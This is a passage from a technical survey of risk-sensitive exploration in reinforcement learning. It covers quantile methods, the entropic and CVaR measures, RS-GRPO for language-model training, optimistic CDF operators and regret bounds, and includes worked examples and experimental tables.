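The lowest window gives a pessimistic value for each action, and the highest gives an optimistic one. A second learner estimates how much reward follows from using each window in each state. It usually picks the window with the highest estimate and sometimes picks one at random. The agent takes the action with the highest value under that window, apart from occasional random actions. At each later step, there is a fixed probability that it chooses a window again. In the chain tests this probability was zero, so the agent kept the same window for a whole episode.

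QUOTA performed nearly as well as the better specialist in each chain, and Zhang and colleagues also report improvements in Atari games and simulated robots. But the second learner must explore too. It learns that a window is useful only after that window has led to reward, so it has to try the windows often enough.

### Randomising the risk level

A simpler approach is to vary the attitude at random. Cho, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Pitfall of Optimism*, argue that any fixed attitude to risk produces lopsided data. If two actions have similar means, an optimistic agent keeps taking the noisier one and learns little about the other. Their method, perturbed quantile regression (PQR), draws new weights for the quantiles each time it chooses an action:

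ξ_i = 1 + Δ_t(N x_i − 1)

The x_i are random shares that add up to 1, and Δ_t sets how far the weights can move from equality. The method replaces negative weights with zero and rescales the rest so they average 1. It then takes the action with the highest weighted average of quantiles. The shares come from a distribution that usually gives most of the total to a few quantiles, so one draw may emphasize the worst outcomes and the next may emphasize the best. Every quantile has the same average weight, so the method favors neither tail in the long run.

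Suppose the agent has learned ten correct quantiles for B, and A always returns 4. At Δ_t = 1, about one draw in seven puts more than a fifth of the weight on B's loss, so the agent takes A. Otherwise it takes B. At Δ_t = 0.1, the loss gets at most 19 per cent of the weight, so B is worth at least 4.3 and the agent always takes it. With this kind of randomness, the agent also avoids actions that are worse under every weighting. It would never choose an action that always returned 3, because A is always better, whereas epsilon-greedy would keep trying it.

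Cho and colleagues prove that the estimated means converge to those of the best risk-neutral policy. The proof assumes that the random weights stay bounded and that the perturbations, measured by the most they can change an action's value, shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The method therefore uses a bound Δ_t proportional to 1/t^1.001, because the sum of 1/t grows without limit. The theorem applies to repeated updates of every state and action, so it does not show that random weights lead an agent to the states it needs to see. It also covers only the mean, so it does not show that the method can learn a CVaR policy.

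One experiment compared the methods on a chain of five states, with the agent starting in the middle. The left end gives a reward of about 10. The right end gives about 5 or about 13 with equal probability, for a mean of 9. DLTV kept going right and still had a poor estimate of the left end after 20,000 steps. When its bonus was multiplied by a random number that could be positive or negative, DLTV eventually found that the left end was better. PQR estimated the return distributions for both ends more accurately than either version of DLTV.

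Cho and colleagues blame the schedule, which had reduced exploration by the time the agent began to try other actions. The bonus's bias towards the right end may be another cause. Under the formula, with their setting of c = 50 and both distributions known exactly, the bonus would favour that end until roughly step 500,000, 25 times the length of the test. A smaller c would end the bias sooner but would also give the agent less reason to explore. Under DLTV, even an untried action gradually loses its bonus, because the schedule depends on total steps. A count-based bonus depends instead on how often the agent has tried each action.

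On 55 Atari games, PQR beat QR-DQN in 39 and the implicit quantile network in 34. Its mean score was 1,121 per cent of a human baseline, against 559 per cent for QR-DQN, but the median rose only from 118 to 124 per cent, so most of the improvement in the mean must have come from a minority of games. Under a stricter protocol, in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, the median rose from 93 to 123 per cent.

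An agent can also learn several value estimates at once, ranging from pessimistic to optimistic, as in *DROP* (Kobayashi, 2024), which was inspired by recordings of dopamine neurons. Each estimate is updated using δ, the gap between its target and its current value. The optimistic estimates replace δ with (exp(βδ) − 1)/β, where β is above 0, so positive gaps count for more than negative ones. At β = 0.1, a gap of +10 becomes 17.2 and a gap of −10 becomes −6.3. The pessimistic estimates reverse this asymmetry. The agent improves its policy using the median of the adjusted gaps, so neither extreme controls it. In simulated control tasks, DROP learned reliably, while a simpler model with different learning rates for positive and negative gaps did poorly. But these tests measure overall learning and do not isolate exploration.

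### When optimism and risk-seeking are the same

Optimism and risk-seeking can be the same calculation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define an optimistic value for a policy π as the best result available from changing it, minus a penalty for the size of the change:

V(s) = max over π̂ of { E_{a∼π̂}[Q(s, a)] − D(π̂ ‖ π) }

Here π̂ is the altered policy and D measures its distance from π. Duality theory for convex risk measures shows that each such measure corresponds to a penalty of this form. (A convex risk measure never penalises diversification but, unlike a coherent one, need not scale with the stakes.) If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions, divided by β, the result is the entropic measure with β above 0:

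V(s) = (1/β) log E_{a∼π}[exp(βQ(s, a))]

Suppose a policy chooses between actions worth 4 and 7 with equal probability, so its mean is 5.5. At β = 1, the altered policy chooses the better action 95 per cent of the time, which raises the mean to 6.86. Subtracting the penalty of 0.50 gives an optimistic value of 6.36. The entropic formula gives the same answer directly.

This kind of risk-seeking avoids the trap in the ten-armed bandit. The exponential applies to the choice of action, while Q averages over the environment's randomness as usual, so an action gets no bonus for being noisy.

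Zhang, Li and colleagues developed the method for teams of agents, where caution can prevent cooperation. Suppose an agent gets 10 for choosing X if its partner also chooses X, −10 if the partner doesn't, and 2 for choosing Y regardless. While the partner is still choosing at random, X has a mean return of 0, so the agent chooses Y. At β = 0.1, X is worth 4.3 and the agent tries it, which gives both agents a chance to learn that they do better by both choosing X. Zhang, Li and colleagues report more reliable coordination on cooperative benchmarks than with risk-neutral learning or earlier optimistic methods. In their equation for agents that learn separately, they assume that actions have predictable effects. Without that assumption, a simple estimate from samples would again reward lucky outcomes caused by randomness in the environment.

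### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Exploration pays off only if the agent will get another try. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, build this idea into the objective itself. Their objective, ReMax, scores a policy by the best of M actions drawn from it:

J(π) = E_μ[ E[ max(μ_{A₁}, …, μ_{A_M}) ] ]

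The A's are the M actions, and μ is a list of possible mean values for the actions, drawn from the agent's beliefs. The objective depends only on epistemic spread, the agent's uncertainty about the means, because μ already averages over the randomness of individual returns. When M = 1, the objective is the ordinary expected reward.

In their simplest example, the agent believes that arm 1 pays 1 and arm 0 pays nothing with probability 0.75, and that the payments are the other way round with probability 0.25. With one attempt, it should always take arm 1, for a value of 0.75. With M = 2, choosing arm 1 twice gains nothing over choosing it once. If the agent takes arm 1 with probability p, the objective is

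0.75(1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.25(1 − p²)

This reaches its maximum of 0.81 at p = 0.75. With M = 3, the best p falls to 0.63. Once the agent knows which arm gives the reward, the best p is 1 for any M, so it stops exploring deliberately without needing a schedule.

How much an agent explores also depends on what it might gain. Suppose arm 0 is worth 2 for certain and arm 1 is worth 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. With M = 2, the best policy takes arm 1 about 31 per cent of the time. If arm 1 had the same mean of 1 but could be worth at most 2, the policy would never take it. In bandits with ten arms and 1,000 rounds, where the agent updated its beliefs from data, ReMax had regret comparable to two standard methods, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling.

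Larger problems need an approximation, because the agent cannot return to the same state and try M actions. Nishimori and colleagues use learned action values to estimate how much an action would improve on the best of M − 1 others. They built this estimate into PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps, and let M take fractional values. On four simplified Atari games, the resulting agent, RePPO, did best with M between 1.2 and 1.4 and beat versions of PPO that had explicit exploration bonuses. On Craftax, a large survival game, it earned 11.87 per cent of the maximum reward. The matching version of PPO earned 11.85 per cent with a bonus for random behaviour and 9.31 per cent without it.

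These deep-learning results only partly support the objective. RePPO has no explicit belief model and relies on fluctuations in its value estimates during training. Nishimori and colleagues say its behaviour looked more like sustained randomness than a directed search for information. A value of M above 1 can cause such randomness even without uncertainty, because it flattens the objective near the best policy and slows convergence.

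### Keeping language models exploring

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems often narrows the range of solutions a language model tries. The model already strongly favours certain solutions before this training, which then reinforces those that work. The chance that a single answer is correct (*pass@1*) rises, but the chance that at least one of k answers is correct (*pass@k*) can stagnate or fall below its level before training. To address this, *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the mean reward on each problem with the entropic measure at β above 0.

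They modify GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. The size of the adjustment for an answer is its *advantage*. In a simple form of GRPO, the advantage is the answer's reward r minus the group's average. In the new version, RS-GRPO, it is

(1/β) ( exp(βr) / average of exp(βr) over the group − 1 )

Suppose the model samples 16 answers to each problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a hard problem where only one answer is correct, that answer's advantage is 0.94 under the standard rule and 2.14 at β = 2. On an easy problem where 15 are correct, each correct answer's advantage is 0.06 under the standard rule and 0.03 at β = 2. The total size of the 16 adjustments is the same for both problems under the standard rule, but at β = 2 it is five times as large for the hard problem.

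Jiang and colleagues first tested the idea on a bandit with 100 arms and fixed rewards. The policy started concentrated around an arm with a reward of 0.6, while the best arm had a reward of 1.0. It reached the best arm when β was 4 or more and otherwise stayed at 0.6. Standard training can make the best arm less likely, because it raises the probability of a rarely chosen arm only slightly and that of a fairly good, often chosen arm much more. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough β always makes the best arm more likely after an update, but that beyond some point a larger β makes the improvement smaller. In the experiment, very large values slowed learning.

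They trained five language models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, using the same shared settings for GRPO and RS-GRPO. They evaluated the models on six sets of mathematics problems, sampling 1,024 answers per problem on five of them and 32 on the largest. RS-GRPO improved pass@k over GRPO and maintained or raised pass@1. Methods that optimise pass@k directly can lose their training signal on easier problems. With 16 answers and k = 4, for example, some give no weight to a problem once more than 75 per cent of answers are correct. RS-GRPO still learns from such problems, which may help keep pass@1 from falling.

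A risk-seeking objective suits this setting because the checker always gives the same answer the same reward. The spread of rewards therefore comes from the model's own choices, and the model can learn to repeat the good ones. With an unreliable checker, the objective would also reinforce wrong answers that were rewarded by mistake. The objective can't help when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, because all the advantages are zero and the training procedure discards the problem. The model still has to find its first correct answer by ordinary sampling.

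## Can an agent be optimistic about the unknown and still averse to loss?

An agent that learns return distributions can make them more favourable where it has little data, instead of adding optimism to a single number. It can then judge the resulting distributions with any degree of caution. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, built an agent that explores this way to learn a good CVaR policy quickly.

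### Moving probability to the best outcome

Their method works on the cumulative distribution function (CDF), written F(x), which is the probability that the return is x or less. The *optimistic distributional operator* lowers it:

optimistic F(x) = max(F(x) − c/√n, 0), for every x below the best possible return

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, and c is a constant that sets the strength of the optimism. At the best possible return, which the designer must supply, the CDF stays at 1. The operator therefore moves a probability of c/√n from the worst outcomes to the best one. The agent then takes the action whose altered distribution has the highest CVaR.

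Lowering the CDF can only raise the CVaR. In the threshold formula for CVaR, the expected shortfall equals the area under the CDF up to the threshold b, so a lower curve means a smaller shortfall for every b.

In effect, the agent skips the worst fraction c/√n of the returns it has seen and averages the next fraction α, as long as the two fractions add up to no more than 1. As n grows, the agent skips less and the average moves down into the true tail. The skipped fraction depends only on n, so it goes to zero however noisy the action is, unlike a bonus proportional to the raw spread of the returns.

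### Where the shift comes from

The size of the shift comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far a CDF estimated from n independent samples can stray from the true one. *Risk-Averse No-Regret Learning in Online Convex Games* (2022) gives it in this form:

P( largest gap between the two CDFs > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true CDF lies within ε of the estimate everywhere. When it does, lowering the estimate by ε gives a curve that is never above the true CDF, so its CVaR is at least the true CVaR. This holds for every α at once because the bound applies to the whole curve. The shift is c/√n with c = √(ln(2/δ)/2), which is about 1.36 for 95 per cent confidence.

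### What the agent pays to learn

In the earlier choice, A always returns 4, while B returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. In this example, the agent maximises CVaR at α = 0.2, knows A's value, and uses c = 0.4 with a best possible return of 10. If exactly a tenth of the returns it observes from B are losses, the shift reduces the estimated probability of a loss to q = max(0, 0.1 − 0.4/√n), and B's optimistic CVaR is 10 − 150q.

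| Tries of B | Shift | Loss probability after the shift | Optimistic CVaR of B | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.100 | 0 | 10 | B |
| 36 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 5 | B |
| 45 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 3.9 | A |
| 64 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 2.5 | A |
| 1,600 | 0.010 | 0.090 | −3.5 | A |
| No limit | 0 | 0.100 | −5 | A |

The agent tries B about 45 times and then switches to A for good, so the last three rows only show where the estimate would go with more data. Its optimism fades but its aversion to loss does not, so it settles on A. Over those 45 tries, it should expect four or five returns of −20. An agent that explores at random can suffer more losses. Epsilon-greedy with ε fixed at 0.1 takes B in 5 per cent of episodes even when it prefers A, so after 10,000 episodes it has tried B about 500 times and lost about 50 times.

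With c = 0.4, a loss in any of the first four tries pushes B's optimistic CVaR below 4, and this happens 34 per cent of the time. The agent then never returns to B, because n stops growing and the shift stays the same. This is harmless here because A is the better choice. But if B's chance of a loss were 0.01, its CVaR would be 8.5 and the agent should prefer it. There would still be a 4 per cent chance that an early loss made the agent give up B permanently.

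A larger c protects against this mistake, but the agent then takes longer to drop B when losses are more common. At c = 1.36, one early loss leaves B's optimistic CVaR at 10. With the original loss probability of 0.1, the agent would need about 510 tries and 51 losses to drop B. A guarantee that covers 1,000 rounds at once needs c = 2.3, and the agent would then still prefer B after all 1,000.

At c = 0.4 the inequality guarantees nothing, because its right-hand side is 1.45 and a probability can't exceed 1. The inequality must hold for every distribution, so it is loose for B. The standard error of B's observed loss rate is 0.3/√n, so a shift of 0.4/√n is enough about nine times in ten once n is large. This is one reason experimenters can do well with a smaller c than the theory requires.

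### Relatives in bandit problems

In 2019, Tamkin and colleagues applied the same inequality to bandits. Their algorithm, CVaR-UCB, lowers each arm's CDF to get an optimistic CVaR, then picks the arm with the highest value. A simpler rule, U-UCB, estimates the CVaR first and then adds a bonus.

The two rules can give very different values for the same data. Such a bonus must cover the largest change in CVaR that a shift in the CDF could cause, which is 150 times the shift for returns between −20 and 10 at α = 0.2. Suppose the agent must also estimate A's value, and A has returned 4 in all 64 tries. With c = 0.4, the shift is 0.05 and the bonus is 7.5, which brings the total to 11.5, above the highest possible return of 10. The CDF method skips the worst 5 per cent of A's returns and averages the next 20 per cent, which gives exactly 4. Because A has never had a bad outcome, this method adds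 no incentive to explore it further.

Experiments support this reasoning. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) compares confidence bounds built from the whole distribution with bounds built from a worst-case rate of change. The distribution-based bounds were consistently tighter for CVaR and the entropic risk measure, and CVaR-UCB, which uses them, had lower CVaR regret than rules that used the worst-case bounds.

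*Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (Baudry, Gautron and colleagues, 2020) uses Thompson sampling instead of optimism to explore. The agent draws a random guess about each arm that is consistent with its data and acts as if the guess were true. The paper's algorithm for bounded returns keeps a list of each arm's past returns and adds the best possible return to it. In each round, it gives the items on each list random weights that add up to 1, computes the CVaR of each weighted list, and picks the arm with the highest CVaR.

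Suppose the agent has tried B ten times and seen one loss. B beats a known A whenever a draw gives the loss less than 4 per cent of the weight, as about a third of draws do. After 100 tries with ten losses, fewer than 1 per cent of draws favour B. The agent therefore explores less as it gathers data, as it does under the optimistic operator, but an unlucky start does not rule B out, because some later draw will favour it.

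Baudry and colleagues tested these methods on a crop simulator in which the agent recommends planting dates for maize. CVaR-UCB generally did better than U-UCB, and Thompson sampling did better than both. The researchers attribute the gap to unnecessarily wide confidence bounds.

### From one choice to many steps

Keramati and colleagues apply the operator inside the distributional Bellman update. Their agent stores return distributions in the same way as C51. After each step, it takes the following actions:

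1. It looks up the stored distribution for every action in the next state.
2. It lowers each CDF by c/√n, using that action's own count.
3. It picks the action whose lowered CDF has the highest CVaR.
4. It multiplies that optimistic distribution by the discount factor, adds the reward, and trains the current estimate to match.
5. It takes the chosen action.

If an action leads to a state where the agent has tried little, the agent's learned estimate for that action includes the optimistic return distribution of that state. The agent will therefore take several steps to reach unfamiliar states.

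The proofs cover the evaluation of a fixed policy. Keramati and colleagues show that the operator never increases the Cramér distance between two distributions, which is the square root of the integrated squared gap between their CDFs. If two CDFs have heights of 0.5 and 0.2 at some return, lowering both by 0.3, with a floor of zero, gives 0.2 and 0, so the gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2. The gap stays the same where both heights are at least 0.3 and disappears where both are below 0.3. Each optimistic update therefore shrinks the distance between two estimates to at most √γ times its previous value, just as the ordinary update does, and repeated updates converge to a single estimate.

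They also prove that the estimated CVaR is optimistic, assuming finite numbers of states and actions and a fixed batch of data. If c is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is at least the true CVaR for every state, action and α. The DKW inequality covers errors in the rewards, but the agent also has to estimate where each action leads. With a direct argument, c grows with the square root of the number of states, while a finer argument needs only logarithmic growth. For 25 states, two actions and 95 per cent confidence, their formulas give c = 29 and c = 8.7 respectively. Even at 8.7, the shift exceeds 1 for the first 75 tries of an action, so the action looks perfect until then.

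Keramati and colleagues prove nothing comparable for control, where the agent improves its policy as it learns. They give no limit on the number of episodes needed and do not prove that the updates converge when the agent picks actions by CVaR. Wang and colleagues later proved such limits for a method that adds a bonus instead. In Keramati and colleagues' method, the agent also chooses the action with the best CVaR in each state, which can miss the best plan for the whole episode. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge this and settle for a policy that ignores past rewards, which they say typically still achieves a high CVaR.

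### Counting in large state spaces

The operator needs n, but exact visit counts are of little use in a continuous state space. Keramati and colleagues replace n with a *pseudo-count*. They train a density model, which assigns a probability to each pair of state and action according to how often the agent has met similar pairs. The *prediction gain* (PG) is how much the log-probability of a pair would rise if the model trained on that pair once more. A familiar pair has a small gain and a new one has a large gain. The pseudo-count is

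n̂ = 1 / ( exp(κ PG/√t) − 1 )

where t is the number of training steps, κ is a constant, and the method treats a negative gain as zero. To see why this works, ignore the factor κ/√t and suppose the model simply records frequencies. One more visit to a pair seen 100 times raises its probability by about 1 per cent, so exp(PG) − 1 is about 0.01 and the pseudo-count is about 100.

The agent needs this number before it acts, and it can't try every action and then undo it. Keramati and colleagues therefore estimate the gain from the gradient of the model's log-probability, which requires no extra real experience. They note that the estimate is biased but report that it worked well. Because of the bias, a value of c in these experiments doesn't translate directly into a confidence level.

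### Three simulated tasks

Keramati and colleagues tested the agent on three tasks, with the goal of maximising CVaR at α = 0.25. The main baseline was the same agent with epsilon-greedy exploration instead of the operator, so the comparison isolates the effect of the exploration method. They tuned both versions, averaged all results over 10 runs, and switched off the baseline's random actions when evaluating its policy.

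The first task is a chain of 25 states in which the agent decides whether to replace an ageing machine. Replacing it ends the episode at a cost that falls from about 23 in the first state to 10 in the last. Keeping it costs almost nothing and moves the agent to the next state, except in the last state, where the cost averages 8 but varies widely. An agent that maximises the mean should never replace the machine, while the CVaR agent should replace it in the last state. An agent that chooses uniformly at random reaches that state about once in 17 million episodes. An ε-greedy agent that already prefers to keep the machine reaches it in only 29 per cent of episodes at ε = 0.1.

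The optimistic agent quickly reached the best possible CVaR and learned much faster than the baseline. The same held at α = 0.1 and α = 0.5. Keramati and colleagues also tried an earlier method that maximises the mean under a CVaR constraint, but they could not get it to work well even on this task and left it out of the others.

In the second task, the agent treats a simulated HIV patient for 1,000 days. Every 20 days it chooses one of two types of drug, both, or neither. The original simulator is deterministic, so every risk measure would give the same value. Keramati and colleagues therefore added noise to the drugs' effects. The optimistic agent clearly beat both the epsilon-greedy version and an implicit quantile network that also used epsilon-greedy exploration.

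The third task uses a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The agent chooses among six insulin doses at the start of a ten-hour episode and after each meal, and random errors affect the size and timing of each dose. Keramati and colleagues tuned both methods on one simulated adult and then tested them on three others. The optimistic agent matched or beat epsilon-greedy on CVaR for all three. They also counted the episodes *during learning* in which a patient's blood sugar became dangerously high or low:

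| Simulated patient | Epsilon-greedy | Optimistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 003 | 11.2% ± 3.6 | 4.2% ± 2.3 |
| Adult 004 | 2.3% ± 0.3 | 1.4% ± 0.6 |
| Adult 005 | 3.3% ± 0.3 | 1.7% ± 0.6 |

The optimistic agent roughly halved the number of severe episodes, although for adult 004 the two ranges just touch. The method has no mechanism for avoiding harm during training. Keramati and colleagues suggest that the agent had fewer bad episodes because it found a safe policy sooner. The baseline's random doses, which continue throughout training, may also explain part of the difference. Keramati and colleagues recommend the method for settings where some outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. The example of A and B shows why, since the agent still has to incur losses before it learns to avoid them.

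### The same operator with the entropic measure

Liang and Luo apply the operator to the entropic measure and supply the missing guarantee for control. They prove that the lowered CDF is the most favourable distribution within the allowed distance of the estimate under any measure that never gives a better distribution a lower value. CVaR, the entropic measure and the mean all meet this condition, so the operator suits each of them.

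In their notation, "F ≥ G" means that distribution F is more optimistic than distribution G. The sign compares the distributions' entropic values, not the heights of their CDFs, and the more optimistic CDF produced by the operator is the lower curve.

In the example, an entropic agent with β = −0.1 and c = 0.4 behaves much like the CVaR agent. B's value rises from −0.68 to 3.3 when n = 64, and the agent drops B after about 50 tries. Over several steps, the entropic agent has an advantage over the CVaR agent because choosing the best entropic value in each state also gives the best plan for the whole episode. Liang and Luo therefore work backwards from the last step to show that, with high probability, the optimistic value in every state is at least the best achievable value. Their regret bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, but also contains a factor exponential in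 |β| times the episode's length.

The exact algorithm is impractical because the number of different returns it has to store can multiply with every step. With ten states and ten steps, it could store a billion. Liang and Luo avoid this by storing only the worst and best possible returns and choosing their probabilities to keep the entropic value the same. At β = −0.1, for instance, a sure return of 4 becomes a 95.7 per cent chance of 10 and a 4.3 per cent chance of −20. The operator then adds the shift to the probability of the best return.

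This shortcut keeps the correct entropic value but discards the distribution's true shape. Liang and Luo also give an algorithm that applies optimism to the estimated transition probabilities, and they prove that it makes the same choices as one that stores a single number for each state and action. An entropic agent can therefore explore optimistically without learning return distributions.

### Searching ahead with CVaR

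An agent with a simulator can do much of its exploring before it acts. Monte-Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used, simulates many possible futures from the current state and runs more simulations of the promising ones. Standard versions store the average return of each action. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces two algorithms, CATSO and PATSO, that store a return distribution for each action instead. CATSO uses a grid of returns, and PATSO uses a list of the returns it has seen, merging neighbours when the list gets too long.

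Neither algorithm lowers the CDF. Each draws a random distribution for every action, much as Baudry and colleagues do, computes its CVaR, and adds a bonus:

bonus = C × (visits to the state)^(1/4) / (tries of the action)^(1/2)

For an action tried 25 times, the bonus is 0.63C after 100 visits to the state and 2C after 10,000. A neglected action therefore becomes more attractive over time, whereas under a fixed c/√n the agent can abandon it forever. Tree search needs this growing bonus because values further down the tree keep changing as the search continues, so an early estimate of an action's value may be out of date.

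Trinh and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated value of the starting state shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations, apart from a small error from CATSO's grid or PATSO's merging. The guarantee is for nested CVaR, but in their experiments they score the chosen actions by static CVaR.

They ran five tasks with 50 random seeds each and tested every recommendation in 200 simulated episodes. The table compares their algorithms with UCT, the standard planner, which maximises the mean return. Two variants of UCT gave similar results.

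| Task | CVaR: UCT | CVaR: CATSO | CVaR: PATSO | Disasters per 200: UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure (α = 0.25) | −10 | 2 | 2 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Driving route (α = 0.05) | −31.7 | −31.4 | −28.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Clifftop shortcut (α = 0.05) | −14.6 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Betting (α = 0.25) | −16.0 | −5.6 | −13.7 | 21.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Guarded maze (α = 0.25) | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

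Both algorithms did much better than UCT on most tasks, but CATSO barely improved on it in the driving task, and PATSO's gain in the betting game was small. Some of the caution also greatly reduces the average reward. In the treasure task, the safe choice gives a reward of 2, while the risky one gives 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise, for a mean of 194. An agent that makes the safe choice to avoid losing 10 receives 192 less per episode on average.

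These results are weak evidence about exploration, since the planners being compared have different goals. Trinh and colleagues credit the improvement to keeping information about the tail, "not better exploration". Planning does make learning safer, because a loss inside the simulator harms no one, but only if the simulator includes rare losses at roughly the right frequency. An agent without such a simulator can learn that frequency only by trying actions for real.

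## How much more data does a risk-averse goal require?

A risk-averse goal depends heavily on rare losses, and an agent has to try an action many times to learn how often it leads to one. Theorists measure this extra difficulty with bounds on regret. A *lower bound* is the least regret that any algorithm will have on at least one task. An *upper bound* guarantees that a particular algorithm's regret stays below a certain level on every task. An algorithm is *minimax-optimal* if its upper bound matches the lower bound, apart from constants and logarithms. For CVaR, the best bounds grow in proportion to 1/√α. For the entropic measure and nested CVaR, they can grow exponentially.

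### The cost of CVaR in a single choice

Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound for bandits with A arms, K episodes and returns between 0 and 1. For any α below one half, every algorithm has an expected CVaR regret on some bandit of at least

(1/(24e)) √((A − 1)K/α)

The corresponding bound for the mean is of order √(AK). At α = 0.05, 1/√α is about 4.5, so the CVaR bound is about 4.5 times as large. The average regret per episode is proportional to √(A/(αK)), so the agent needs about 20 times as many episodes to reach the same level.

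The proof uses arms that pay 1 when they succeed and 0 when they fail. An ordinary arm fails with probability α. The worst fraction α of its outcomes are all failures, so its CVaR is 0. A better arm fails with probability α − ε, and its CVaR is ε/α. If α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the ordinary arm fails 5 per cent of the time and the better arm fails 4 per cent of the time. Their means differ by 0.01 and their CVaRs by 0.2.

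The agent can tell these arms apart only by how often they fail. It needs about 1,900 tries for a difference of 0.01 to be twice the standard error of the observed failure rate. For the same CVaR gap of 0.2, it needs about 900 tries at α = 0.1 and 9,900 at α = 0.01. CVaR multiplies any error in the failure rate by 1/α, which on its own would multiply the data needed by 1/α². But the observed rate is also less noisy when failures are rare, so the data needed grows only roughly as 1/α.

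To turn this into a bound for every algorithm, Wang and colleagues compare two bandits. In the first, arm 1 fails with probability α − ε and all the others fail with probability α. Any algorithm will leave at least one of the other arms neglected, trying it at most K/(A − 1) times on average. In the second bandit, that arm instead fails with probability α − 2ε, which makes it the best. With ε = √((A − 1)α/(8K)), the agent gets too little data from the neglected arm to tell the two bandits apart reliably. If it mostly takes arm 1, it does badly in the second bandit, and otherwise it does badly in the first. In one of them it is likely to lose at least ε/α in about half of the episodes, which adds up to the order of √(AK/α). The construction needs K to be at least (A − 1)/(2α), a stricter condition than the theorem states, because otherwise the neglected arm would have a negative failure probability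 in the second bandit.

The same argument covers tasks with many steps. Suppose the states form a tree, each action leads to a different branch, and the only reward comes at the end. Each sequence of actions is then one arm of a very large bandit. With two actions and ten steps, there are 1,023 states and 1,024 arms. The lower bound becomes √(SAK/α), where S is the number of states.

### A bonus that fits the tail

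CVaR-UCB, the bandit rule that lowers each arm's CDF, has a regret bound proportional to 1/α, although Wang and colleagues note that it may work better in practice when α is not very small. Their own rule, Bernstein-UCB, achieves 1/√α. It starts from the threshold formula for CVaR. For each arm and each threshold b, it averages the observed shortfalls below b and subtracts

√(2αL/N) + L/N

Here N is the number of times the agent has tried the arm, and L is log(AK/δ), where δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. For each arm, the rule then finds the threshold that gives the highest CVaR, and it takes the arm with the highest result. Underestimating the shortfall overestimates the CVaR, so the agent is optimistic.

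The improvement comes from the α under the square root. At the best threshold, which is the α-quantile, at most a fraction α of outcomes have any shortfall, so the variance of the shortfall is at most α. Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter bound when the variance is small, while the simpler Hoeffding bound depends only on the shortfall's range. For example, with two arms, 100,000 episodes, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.05, the Bernstein bonus adds about 0.28 to an arm's CVaR after 10,000 tries. A bonus of √(L/N) on the shortfall, which ignores the variance, would add 0.78.

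An earlier rule, Brown-UCB, used only a term like √(α/N). This is enough for continuous returns, but it can fail to be optimistic when returns take only a few values, as in the lower-bound construction. The L/N term in Bernstein-UCB fixes this. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret of Bernstein-UCB is at most 4L√(AK/α) + 16AL²/α, which matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with K.

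### From one choice to many steps

*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proved the first regret bound for CVaR in tasks with several steps. The algorithm estimates the probability of each next state, then moves a little probability from each to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. It moves more probability for actions with less data, so the agent plans as if unfamiliar actions might lead to this ideal state. The bound applies to any distortion measure that limits the weight on each quantile. For CVaR, that limit is 1/α.

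Bastani and colleagues conjectured that using a bonus for optimism could improve the bound, and Wang and colleagues proved that it does. Their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI, extends UCBVI, a standard method for the mean that combines upper confidence bounds with backward planning. It assumes that the agent knows how rewards are distributed and has to learn only where its actions lead. In each episode, the agent takes the following steps:

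1. It estimates the probability of each next state from its counts so far.
2. It works backwards from the last step. For every state and remaining budget, it computes each action's expected shortfall, subtracts a bonus, and picks the action with the lowest result.
3. It chooses the starting budget b that maximises b minus the estimated shortfall divided by α.
4. It runs the episode, subtracts each reward from the budget, and adds what it has seen to its counts.

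With a Hoeffding bonus of √(L/N), the regret is of order √(SAHK)/α, where H is the number of steps. The Bernstein bonus depends instead on how much the shortfall varies between possible next states. The variances at the H steps add up to the variance of the whole episode's shortfall, which is at most 1 when returns lie between 0 and 1, so the Bernstein bonus removes the factor √H from the regret.

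The remaining gap to the lower bound is a factor of 1/√α. To close it, Wang and colleagues had to show that the variance of the shortfall is close to α, which is true if the agent's starting budget is close to the α-quantile. They could prove this only by assuming that every policy's return is continuous, with a density that never falls below some positive level. Many tasks violate this assumption, including any game with whole-number scores.

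Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, proved the better rate for the same algorithm without the assumption. The agent scores a starting budget b as b minus its mean shortfall divided by α. A budget of 0 scores 0, because rewards are never negative and so there is no shortfall. The budget the agent chooses must score at least as well, so its estimated mean shortfall is at most αb, and therefore at most α. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is never more than its mean, so the variance of the true shortfall is at most α plus the estimation error, whether or not the budget is near the quantile.

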